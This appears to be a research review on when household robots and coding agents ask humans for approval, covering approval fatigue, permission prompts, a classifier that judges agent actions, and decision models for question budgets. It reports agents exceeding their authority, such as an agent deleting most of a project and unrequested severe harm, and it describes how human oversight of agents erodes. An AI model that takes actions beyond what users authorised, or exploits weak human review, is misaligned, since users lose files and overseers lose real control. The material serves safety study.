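If a real person had been answering, 48% of the calls in the fruit task would have been repeats. Removing them would still have left at least one call in each of the 88 runs, whereas raising the threshold for asking would probably have removed some first calls too. A robot may need to repeat a question because the scene can change after the first answer, but it could first check whether anything relevant has changed.

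The same models often failed to ask when they should have. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, recognised the danger to the person in all 100 runs of the fruit task but never called for help, and every run ended unsafely. Across seven tasks with hazards, GPT-4o called for help in 27% of runs, and the other four models did so in 0% to 14%. The low rates are partly reasonable because the robot could have dealt with some of these hazards alone, for example by moving a power strip before watering a plant, but the failures in the fruit task are harder to excuse.

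GPT-4o also raised false alarms. In a task where the robot could safely light a candle, it initially reported a fire hazard in 88 of 100 runs but never called for help. Unlike a simple gate that asks whenever a score exceeds a threshold, a planner like this decides whether to ask in a separate step, where it can ask needlessly or fail to ask when it should. Making it better at recognising hazards might therefore do little to change how often it asks. Newer models may behave differently. The hazards were familiar, and the models' standard instructions included general safety rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often a planner would ask about an unlisted hazard.

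### Whether people would catch a real hazard

Most of the experiments with people measured comfort, willingness to help or how well the robot did its job. *ProCompNav* (2026), for example, includes a study of comfort in which a robot searched for an object and asked three yes/no questions about it. The study compared asking the questions one after another following a long wait with asking them at intervals following a short one. Participants were told that they did not have to answer perfectly, which is sensible in a study of comfort but means the results don't show how reliably people answer.

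The 29.3% of requests that got accurate help in the office game can't be used as an estimate of r. Helping the mail robot took time and effort, so players who didn't want to bother mostly ignored it or refused. Approving a household robot's request takes only a tap, so a householder who doesn't want to bother might say yes instead. Such reflexive approval was very unlikely to show up in the office game, because players gained nothing by saying yes without following through.

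People also had little time to grow tired of the questions. The first office study took 35 minutes, and a session of EgoAsk lasted about an hour. Xu and colleagues brought people back only once, and Stiber and colleagues' three-week trial had no safety questions. None of these experiments exposed people to weeks of needless safety questions and then tested whether they would stop a real hazard.

Researchers could run such a test by staging a hazard, such as a lamp cord looped through the handle of a plastic pitcher that looks like glass. The robot would ask one group about the pitcher on the first day and another group after three weeks of ordinary use. If 90% of the first group and 70% of the second stopped the robot, then by a standard calculation, about 62 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% would take about 200 per group.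 Each person could face only one staged hazard, because anyone who caught the first would be looking out for the next.

The smaller version would need no more participants than the first office study, but half of them would need a robot at home for three weeks. The researchers would also have to get the hazard into the house without the resident noticing. People who know they are in a study may trust that nothing dangerous can happen, which would make them more likely to approve the robot's request. The comparison between the two groups would therefore be more informative than either group's score alone.

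## How users of software agents answer permission prompts

A software company has already run a version of the staged-hazard test with *coding agents*, programs in which a language model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. Before a coding agent runs a command or changes a file, it can pause and show a permission prompt. The user can approve the action, refuse it, or tell the agent not to ask again about actions of that kind.

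Permission prompts from software agents ask for approval, so they resemble a household robot's queries more closely than hospital or smoke alarms do. Some people answer dozens or hundreds a day, and the software can log every answer.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

The most detailed figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a report by Anthropic on its widely used coding agent. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's March report, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. But when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject it 39% of the time.

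Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click without reading. The rate alone is poor evidence for that. If 3% of commands were bad, users who refused exactly those commands would approve 97% of prompts, but so would users who refused 3% of prompts at random and let nearly every bad command through. In the household example, where one query in 556 concerns a real hazard, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99.8% of requests and a person who never reads them would approve 100%.

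Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts, which shows that they are willing to say no but is only weak evidence that they read the prompts less carefully. A plan gives them much more to disagree with, and they may reject one only because they would prefer a different approach.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation but cannot rule out that the agents' code improved, which would justify approving more and commenting less.

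Even the experienced reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' submissions, far below 97%. People may examine finished code more carefully than the steps an agent takes to produce it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers, 64% of whom often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. A robot's owner might similarly inspect the tidied room but pay little attention to the questions the robot asked while tidying it.

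### One dangerous command

To measure how often people approve bad commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, which gave the researchers a command they knew was bad. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the prompt did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

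Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a language model that judges each action in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier agreed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

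These testers rarely caught what the classifier missed, although people are often kept in charge of approvals for that purpose. They stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%. Having both the classifier and a tester review every command would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce such a drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Some of the difference could therefore come from who reached the later prompts, since someone who approves everything immediately reaches the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one. Long sessions may also have involved harder work.

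About 83% of testers approved the command early, before a long run of prompts could have worn them down, so repetition within the session explains at most a small part of the failure. These testers may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their ordinary work, failed to understand the command, or cared little about what happened in a test environment.

The setting makes the 13.6% hard to apply elsewhere. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work, but knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The result also doesn't distinguish testers who didn't read the command from those who read it and saw nothing wrong. Telling a second group to look for danger in the same commands would have separated the two.

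Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and promotes automatic approval partly so that agents can work for longer without interruption. Its March report was less favourable to the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. It blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent, for instance because the user had approved something similar before. Anthropic wrote that switching to automatic approval would arguably be a step backwards for people who check every action carefully.

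Anthropic also examined real work sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The planted command is stronger evidence that people approve without checking, because everyone who approved it made a mistake.

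### Tired or poorly informed

A person can read a prompt carefully and still lack the information to answer it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line, the least informative form in use.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied how much information permission prompts gave. Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke a restriction the user set earlier, such as sending an auditor only summary totals. People approved 55% of these unsafe requests when a conventional prompt briefly described the action, and 24% when the prompt also showed the original restriction, the relevant history and a plain statement of the consequence. With the more detailed prompt, they took about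 twice as long over each decision (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16) and approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests.

Twelve decisions are too few to produce much fatigue, so missing information probably caused many of the errors with the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging the same facts around the consequence, instead of listing them chronologically, lowered unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

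*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who worked outside the software industry, the closest match to household users. One group of 34 approved or refused each of 18 actions that a simulated assistant proposed during a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described every action in everyday language, and participants spent about eight seconds on each.

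This group refused about 60% of the seven excessive actions and approved 94% of the necessary ones. One of the excessive actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful, and 30 of the 34 participants approved it. Excluding that call, they refused 68% of the excessive actions. When the assistant proposed to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 65% refused.

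| Study | Prompts per person | Requests to refuse | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, asked about every action | 18 | 7 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 | 6 | 45% |
| Anthropic, paid testers | Up to 50 or more | 1 | 14% |

People did worst where bad requests were rarest, which fits the experiments on rare targets. The studies also differ in wording, subject and participants, so rarity may not be the main reason. But in both of the small studies, people saw a bad request every two or three prompts, so they got far more practice at saying no than they would with a household robot.

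### Switching the prompts off

Many users of coding agents have stopped answering at least some prompts. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic puts rules that allow any command at 5%, and rules with nearly the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program, at another 43%. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62% of users had turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants reported using "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

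Some experienced users of software agents have apparently replaced answering permission prompts with watching the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about 20% of Claude Code sessions run with full automatic approval and that the share rises with experience. Usage records cited by Wu and colleagues show that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A household robot's owner cannot watch its work this way from another room.

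Vendors now encourage the change. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the coding-agent company Cursor, say that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts, and Cursor has introduced its own automatic review. By 12 November, the classifier had become the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Future approval logs will therefore come increasingly from people who chose to answer prompts, and who are probably more careful than average.

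### Reports of damaged files

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. They identified inadequate user review as a contributing cause in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports involved both.

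One user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The protection was still off when the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Even short prompts caused trouble when they were uninformative. A request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. "Shall I move the lamp?" has the same weakness because it names the action but doesn't mention the cord.

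Zhong and colleagues classed 158 of the 290 reports as confirmed harm, while the others described weaknesses or demonstrations of what could go wrong. The collection also leaves out bad commands that users refused, because people seldom post about a prompt that worked, so it cannot be used to estimate how reliably users answer prompts. It also does not prove that automatic approval increases damage. Automatic approval played a part in 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began with prompts off, although the two figures cover different products and periods.

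### How people decide which prompts to read

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another often approved requests in a rush to finish something.

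About 77% of users said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Like the nurses who responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms, they decide what deserves attention from a quick impression of the danger. This is a reasonable way to handle hundreds of prompts, but it means a robot's routine request to move a lamp would get little attention.

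These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues think they probably underestimate the share of people who have become less careful. People with strong views about permissions may also have been more likely to volunteer. In *Options, Not Clicks*, only three of 16 people said they read prompts carefully, so the share who say they do varies widely between samples.

Knowing about the risks does not seem to be enough to make people review an agent's actions closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjustment for how much and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also approved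 six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did. Knowledge probably doesn't make people careless, and heavy users may differ in ways the survey did not measure. Still, the results give little reason to expect that warning robot owners about accidents would make them read the questions.

Salerno and colleagues also conclude that designers of systems that learn from their users shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may reflect fatigue or time pressure. A robot that stopped asking about lamps after 50 quick approvals could turn one resident's inattention into a standing rule for the whole household.

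### From the keyboard to the home

A household robot that asks ten questions a day demands much less of its user than a coding agent that asks hundreds. Its user might never become as inattentive as the testers who had answered more than 50 prompts in one session, especially since attention to warnings partly recovers overnight. If so, a question budget could restore less attention, because the user would have lost less of it.

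The tester figures also suggest a limit on how much a question budget could help. If fewer questions raised answer reliability from 5% to 17%, each remaining question would be 3.4 times as likely to stop a hazard. A budget that dropped questions at random would have to keep about 30% of them to prevent as many accidents as before. This assumes that the whole difference came from the number of prompts, an assumption that favors the budget.

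The robot in the household example asks about six or seven real hazards a year. Its users could plausibly stop about four of them if they answer like the people in Yan's study, or about one if they answer like Anthropic's testers.

Physical consequences could make people more careful, because a falling pitcher is easier to imagine than a lost file. But developers can often undo a mistake. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, where approving without much thought may be sensible. A broken pitcher can't be restored from a backup, so habits that people learn from software could do more harm in a home.

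Household users also have less technical expertise than most of the people in these studies, but they know a good deal about lamps and glassware. Yan's participants did fairly well when prompts described familiar actions in plain words, and a robot can describe the dangers its designers anticipated in the same way. Spelling out the consequence helped Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, but a robot cannot do that for a hazard its designers didn't list. The person has to spot the hazard, such as a cord, and can still approve the action with one tap without looking.

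## Mathematical models of a limited question budget

The share of hazards that a robot's questions stop is the product of how often it asks about them and how often people then stop the action:

$$\text{share of hazards stopped} = \text{sensitivity} \times r$$

where r is answer reliability. A question budget usually lowers sensitivity, and a designer who adopts one is betting that r will rise enough to make up for it.

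The robot in the household example asks about 90% of hazards and asks its users ten needless questions a day. Suppose a more selective robot asks about 60% of hazards and 0.5% of harmless actions, or about one needless question a day. It stops more hazards than the first robot only if its users are more than 1.5 times (0.9 / 0.6) as likely to refuse a hazardous action when asked.

This gets harder as the first robot's users stop a larger share of the hazards it asks about. If they stop 13.6%, the share of Anthropic's paid testers who blocked a dangerous command, the stricter robot's users have to stop more than 20.4%. If the first group stops 60%, the second has to stop more than 90%. Once the first group stops more than two thirds, the stricter robot cannot do better, because r cannot exceed 1. A budget can therefore help most in a household that has almost stopped reading the questions.

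The table extends the comparison to other budgets, under the same assumption that the scores of harmless and hazardous actions follow bell curves of equal width. The last two columns show how many times as reliable people would have to be, compared with users who get ten needless questions a day, for the household to be equally safe.

| Needless questions | Sensitivity with a higher threshold | Reliability needed with a higher threshold | Reliability needed if the robot drops questions at random |
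|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 a day | 83% | 1.08 times | 2 times |
| 2 a day | 73% | 1.24 times | 5 times |
| 1 a day | 64% | 1.41 times | 10 times |
| 1 a week | 40% | 2.3 times | 70 times |

Halving the questions by raising the threshold reduces sensitivity so little that people would need to be only 8% more reliable to compensate, whereas after a random cut they would need to be twice as reliable. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that hazardous actions tend to score higher than harmless ones. For an unlisted hazard that looks harmless to the robot, the last column may be more accurate.

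At the best threshold, losing another 1% of the remaining sensitivity would raise r by 1% of its current value. Nobody can yet find this threshold for a home, because nobody has measured how r changes with the number of questions a household gets.

### When one question is worth asking

The product describes a whole stream of questions, but the robot has to decide about one lamp at a time. Let p be the probability that the action is hazardous, H the harm if the hazard goes ahead, and c the cost of a question in time and annoyance. If the robot acts without asking, the expected harm is pH. If it asks, the household pays c, and the harm still happens when the person misses the hazard, so the expected cost is c + (1 − r)pH. Asking is cheaper when

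$$p > \frac{c}{rH}$$

This leaves out the cost of stopping harmless actions by mistake, which would raise the threshold a little.

Suppose c is 1 and H is 1,000, meaning that people would answer 1,000 questions to avoid the accident. If users are perfectly reliable, the robot should ask when the chance of a hazard exceeds 0.1%. If they answer like the testers, whose r is 0.136, the threshold rises to about 0.74%. In the household example, 0.18% of questions concern a real hazard, so on average they are worth asking a perfectly reliable person but not someone like the testers. They become worth asking when r exceeds about 0.56.

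That 0.18% is an average over strong and weak suspicions. On the bell-curve assumption, an action that only just reaches the example robot's threshold has about a 0.017% chance of being hazardous, which is too low to justify a question even if r is 1. With perfectly reliable users, a robot that applied the rule to each action separately would ask before 75% of hazardous actions and ask 2.4 needless questions a day. If r were 0.136, it would ask before 50% of hazardous actions and ask one needless question about every three days.

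The rule treats r as fixed, but over-asking matters because each question may make people answer the others less carefully. A designer can add that damage to the price. If the robot asks about k real hazards a day, and one more daily question lowers r by d, the condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c}{rH} + \frac{k\,d}{r}$$

The example robot asks about 0.018 real hazards a day. Suppose r is 0.5 and each extra daily question lowers it by one percentage point, an illustrative figure. When H is 1,000, annoyance contributes 0.2% to the threshold and the damage to other answers contributes 0.036%. When H is 100,000, as it might be for a serious fire, annoyance contributes only 0.002%, but the damage to other answers still contributes 0.036%. The threshold therefore never falls to zero, however bad the harm, and for very serious hazards the main reason to hold back a question is to protect the answers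 to other questions.

The CATWAY gate uses a similar calculation with a fixed loss per question. Derner's table assigns a loss of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 1 to asking about a clear one, 2 to asking about an unsafe one and 4 to refusing a clear one. If an instruction is either clear or unsafe, and p is the chance that it is unsafe, the average loss is 20p for executing it and 1 + p for asking. Asking has a lower average loss than executing once p passes 1/19, or about 5.3%, and refusing has the lowest above 60%.

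The formula c/(rH) also gives 1/19 when c = 1, H = 20 and r = 0.95. The results match because, as Derner explains, a penalty of 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction corresponds to a robot that executes a confirmed unsafe instruction one time in 20. The threshold therefore depends on the assumption that the check after a question nearly always works.

If r is lowered from 0.95 to 0.3 or below, asking is never the best choice. The robot should execute the instruction if the chance of danger is below one in six and refuse it otherwise. This is because asking someone who approves almost everything is little different from going ahead, and the penalty for refusing a clear instruction is only 4. For a robot with inattentive users, leaving the lamp alone may be better than asking about it.

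CATWAY's threshold is also about 29 times the 0.18% in the household example, so a robot with these losses would ask few of the example's questions. Even the highest loss that Derner tried for an unsafe execution, 100, lowers the threshold only to 1/99. A threshold of 1 in 556, or 0.18%, would require a loss of 557. The losses represent an operator's preferences and came from tests in which unsafe instructions were common, so they are not estimates of the harm from a household accident.

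This scheme assigns the same losses to the first question of the day as to the tenth. However, an operator can change the losses without refitting the part of the gate that estimates probabilities, so a designer who knew how quickly people tired could raise the losses for asking as the day went on. Doubling them would raise the threshold for asking from 1/19 to 1/9.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) allows for imperfect answers. A simulated robot arm has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a scripted person what went wrong. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The robot should ask if its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right.

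Doubling the penalty for asking a question to 6 lowers the threshold to 24%, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. Less reliable answers can also lower the threshold. If the person were right only 50% of the time and wrong 35% of the time, the threshold would be 24% even with the original penalty of 3.

### Caps, thresholds and prices

The simplest question budget is a daily cap. Suppose about ten situations a day pass the robot's threshold for asking, but it may ask only three questions and uses them on the first three situations. It then asks about roughly 30% of the hazards it has flagged, so its sensitivity falls from 90% to 27%. People would have to become 3.3 times as reliable to make up for that. The estimate assumes that hazards are equally likely at any hour. If most of the dangerous work happens around dinner, the robot may have used up its questions by then.

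The robot's behavior after its last question matters as much as the size of the cap. If it carries out every remaining flagged action, 70% of the flagged hazards go ahead. If it declines them all, it prevents those hazards but leaves about seven jobs a day undone, nearly all of them harmless.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) reports that limiting software agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on users' attention by 73%, 52% and 36%, while the agents' reward fell by only 7.1, 4.0 and 2.8 points. Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced that demand by only 16%. For ordinary tasks, this is good evidence that most questions beyond the first few add little. But preventing one accident in 10,000 actions would hardly change the average reward, so the results could look the same even if a limit blocked the question that would have prevented it.

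A robot could also hold its questions and ask the most important first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that compete for one person's attention. In this model, answering questions in descending order of importance is best if only the person can supply the missing information and the agents have no other work to do while they wait. An agent can also find the information itself and withdraw its question, as a robot might by looking at the lamp from the other side. Ranking helps only if jobs can wait and the robot can tell which questions are important.

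Raising the threshold keeps the robot from spending its budget on whatever happens first. Under the bell-curve assumption, a robot that does this and asks three needless questions a day still asks about 78% of all hazards, compared with 27% under the first-come cap. But an unlisted hazard may not score highly, so the threshold can drop the dangers the robot understands least. If the snagged cord looks ordinary to the robot, a higher threshold suppresses that question every time, whereas the cap lets it through on some days by luck.

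A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) describes a system that warns drivers of hidden hazards and sets its threshold from a permitted false-alarm rate. Permitted rates of 1%, 2% and 5% produced 58, 107 and 262 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving. These figures are rough because they come from only 6, 11 and 27 alarms in about six minutes of recordings. A household robot's budget should state the number of questions per day, because people can't easily tell from a percentage how many they will have to answer.

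Weighting the budget by severity is the most sensible approach in theory. The robot asks when r × p × H exceeds c, so it will interrupt people for a small chance of a fire but not for the same chance of a chipped saucer. Designers can assign a value of H, the harm, to a hot stove in advance, but the robot has to estimate H itself for an unlisted hazard. If it estimates that only a cheap lamp is at risk and sets H at 50, a 0.18% chance of trouble gives an expected harm of 0.09, and it doesn't ask. If the cord would in fact pull a heavy pitcher onto a toddler, the estimate of H is too low by a factor of thousands, and the robot should have asked.

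Designers also can't rely on just telling a language model the penalty for asking a question. The vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not change how often they asked when the penalty changed fourfold. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) found that six models sought help more often when the penalty for waiting was highest than when there was none, by 3.7 to 15.1 percentage points. Models also kept seeking help when doing so guaranteed a lower score. A penalty is therefore more likely to work if ordinary software outside the model does the arithmetic and enforces the result.

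### A score that punishes caution

Developers also set a price on questions, sometimes without meaning to, when they choose how to score a robot. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, simulated a robot that helps residents over several days. Each day has 12 hourly steps, and at each step the robot can ask what the person intends, what help they need, or both. The researchers score it by

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{ask rate}}$$

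where accuracy is the share of steps in which the robot gives the right help and the ask rate is the number of questions per step.

Suppose a household robot takes 10,000 steps, asks no questions and succeeds in 95% of the steps, for a utility of 0.95. If it asks 500 questions and avoids one harmful mistake as a result, its accuracy rises to 0.9501, but its utility falls to 0.9501 divided by 1.05, or about 0.905. A developer who chose between the two versions by utility would therefore pick the one that asks nothing and makes the harmful mistake.

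To leave the score unchanged, the 500 questions would have to turn 475 failed steps into successes, or 95 for every 100 questions. Under the rule based on harm, with H at 1,000 and reliable users, a question is worth asking if it has a 0.1% chance of preventing the accident.

The score makes more sense in *PACT*, where the aim is to learn what somebody wants, because a wrong guess about which object to fetch does little damage and a robot that asks at every step is tiresome. He and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalizes every question equally. It also counts every failed step equally, so a fire has the same weight as a wrongly chosen cup. This would become a problem if a manufacturer used the score for a robot whose questions are also its last check against accidents.

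The main trained version of PACT has a similar bias in its reward. The robot earns 1 for correctly acting without asking and loses 1 for skipping a question it needed to ask. A necessary question earns 1 minus a fixed penalty for asking, and an unnecessary one loses the penalty. To maximise this reward at a single step, the robot should ask only when the probability that a question is necessary exceeds (1 + penalty)/3. Even with no penalty, it would not ask about a danger with a probability below one third. Another version compares the penalty for asking with the loss from an error, so a developer could set a much lower threshold for severe harm.

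PACT also has a daily cap. The robot considers how many questions remain, and when none are left it has to act on its best guess. The simulated residents answer every question truthfully, however many they have already been asked. In effect r is always 1, so the experiment can measure how many interruptions a cap prevents but not whether it makes people more attentive.

He and colleagues found that the methods that asked the most questions were not generally the most efficient, and that two of the trained versions often asked more early on and fewer once they had built up a history. A household robot could learn about cords this way. The approach works for preferences and routines, which recur, but an unlisted hazard may turn up only once.

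### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when r falls as questions accumulate. The setting is a coding agent whose actions a software guard either allows or sends to a human reviewer. After ℓ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

$$r(\ell) = \max\big(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - C)\big)$$

where C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%.

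Turan labelled 125 actions by hand: 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones the guard should block. A language model or a fixed rule gave each action a risk score, and the simulation sent every action that scored above a threshold to the reviewer. A dangerous action got through if its score was too low for review or if the tired reviewer approved it.

| Capacity (reviews) | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions that got through at that share | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
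|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending fewer actions for review let some dangerous ones past the guard, but it also left the reviewer less tired when checking the rest. The benefit outweighed the loss until the share of actions sent for review fell below about two thirds. Beyond that point, the guard missed more dangerous actions than the less tired reviewer could make up for.

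This result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire. If they never tired, each extra review could only catch more danger, and sending everything for review would be safest. Turan states that the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about people. The simulation therefore shows only that over-asking can make oversight less safe if people tire in roughly this way. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, whereas most of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command even when fresh.

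The best share of actions to send for approval, 64% to 72%, should not become a target for household robots. Most reviews in Turan's paper had a real chance of catching a dangerous action because two thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 in the household example. A robot that sent 64% of its 200 daily actions for approval would ask 128 questions a day.

The household case depends even more on recovery, which the formula leaves out. Suppose C is 10 and people recover completely overnight. Ten questions a day would then never tire them, and the example robot would stop 90% of hazards, compared with 60% for the stricter robot. If people never recovered, users of the example robot would fall to 20% reliability after 50 questions, on the fifth day, while users of the stricter robot would take about 50 days to reach that level. Over the first year, the example robot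 would still stop more hazards, about 19% compared with 16%.

The stricter robot does better only if people recover partly, so that one question a day keeps them noticeably more reliable than ten. Attention to computer security warnings recovered partly overnight, but that is weak evidence about how well people catch real hazards. Researchers who want to set a household budget need to measure recovery at least as much as the decline within a session.

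Turan credits the main ideas to earlier work on *learning to defer*, in which a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) introduced DeCCaF, a system that accounts for how costly each kind of error is and how many cases each person can handle. In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

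DeCCaF assigns a whole set of cases together, so it can fill each analyst's limited time with the cases where that person's judgement is most useful. This is much better than a first-come cap, but a household robot usually has to decide whether to ask about the lamp before it knows what other questions will come up that day. The simulated analysts make errors at rates that don't depend on how many cases they have already reviewed, so the limit keeps their workload feasible, but reducing it would not make them more accurate.

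*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes FALCON, a system that accounts for tiredness in the people it consults. Its simulated people improve slightly over their first few cases and then decline. One example curve starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100% and later falls towards 70%. FALCON counts the cases a person has handled and learns when to give them another, allowing for the effect on their later answers. In image-classification tests, it beat methods that treated people's accuracy as constant, and it did so whatever share of the cases the program decided itself.

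FALCON's training sets both an upper and a lower limit on the person's workload. A household robot might need a lower limit too, because the warm-up in the fatigue curve suggests that a person who gets a question once a month may never become good at answering. But each FALCON episode has only 100 or 200 cases, after which the simulated person starts afresh, and the images do not include hazards as rare as one in 10,000. Like Turan's simulation, FALCON shows how to use a fatigue curve once someone has measured it.

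### Why a robot may have to keep asking

These models all give reasons to ask less, but a theorem about irreparable mistakes is a reason not to cut questions too far. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. A wrong action risks catastrophe, which the paper defines as any irreparable harm, and the agent never observes how large the risk was. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step.

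According to the theorem, if the agent's rate of asking falls to zero over time, its probability of catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case. This is true even if the mentor could have avoided catastrophe completely.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. A different action may be right in each region, and an answer about one region doesn't help the agent in any other. If the agent asks too rarely, it never asks about most regions and has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries a small risk of catastrophe, but the risks accumulate. An agent that guesses wrong 5,000 times, with a 0.1% risk each time, has less than a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

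The theorem concerns an agent that keeps reducing its rate of questions towards zero. A daily cap does not necessarily have this effect, because an agent could ask three questions a day indefinitely. However, the theorem does not show that three questions a day are enough.

But Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent can let its rate of asking fall to zero while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, if the mentor follows a rule from a known family that is simple enough to learn. "Simple enough" means that the family has a finite Littlestone dimension, or that it has a finite VC dimension and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how many different patterns of decisions the family can produce.

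The agent in the proof gives each candidate rule a weight, checks the rules against the mentor's answers at random moments, and lowers the weight of rules that don't match them, which makes mistakes rare. It also asks the mentor before taking an action if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. This limits how dangerous any one mistake can be.

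The second part assumes *local generalization*, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. This can fail in practice. If the camera cannot see whether a snagged cord runs through the pitcher's handle, the safe and dangerous scenes look identical to the robot, so it may apply the answer from one to the other. The theorem requires a measure of similarity that separates such scenes, and building one is much of the original problem.

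The guarantee also requires the mentor's decision rule to stay fixed, which rules out a mentor who tires as the agent asks more questions. It compares the agent with the mentor, not with perfect safety, so if the mentor approves dangerous actions without looking, an agent that learns to do the same meets the standard. Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, but the evidence on permission prompts suggests that a household user who gets many questions may not be that safe.

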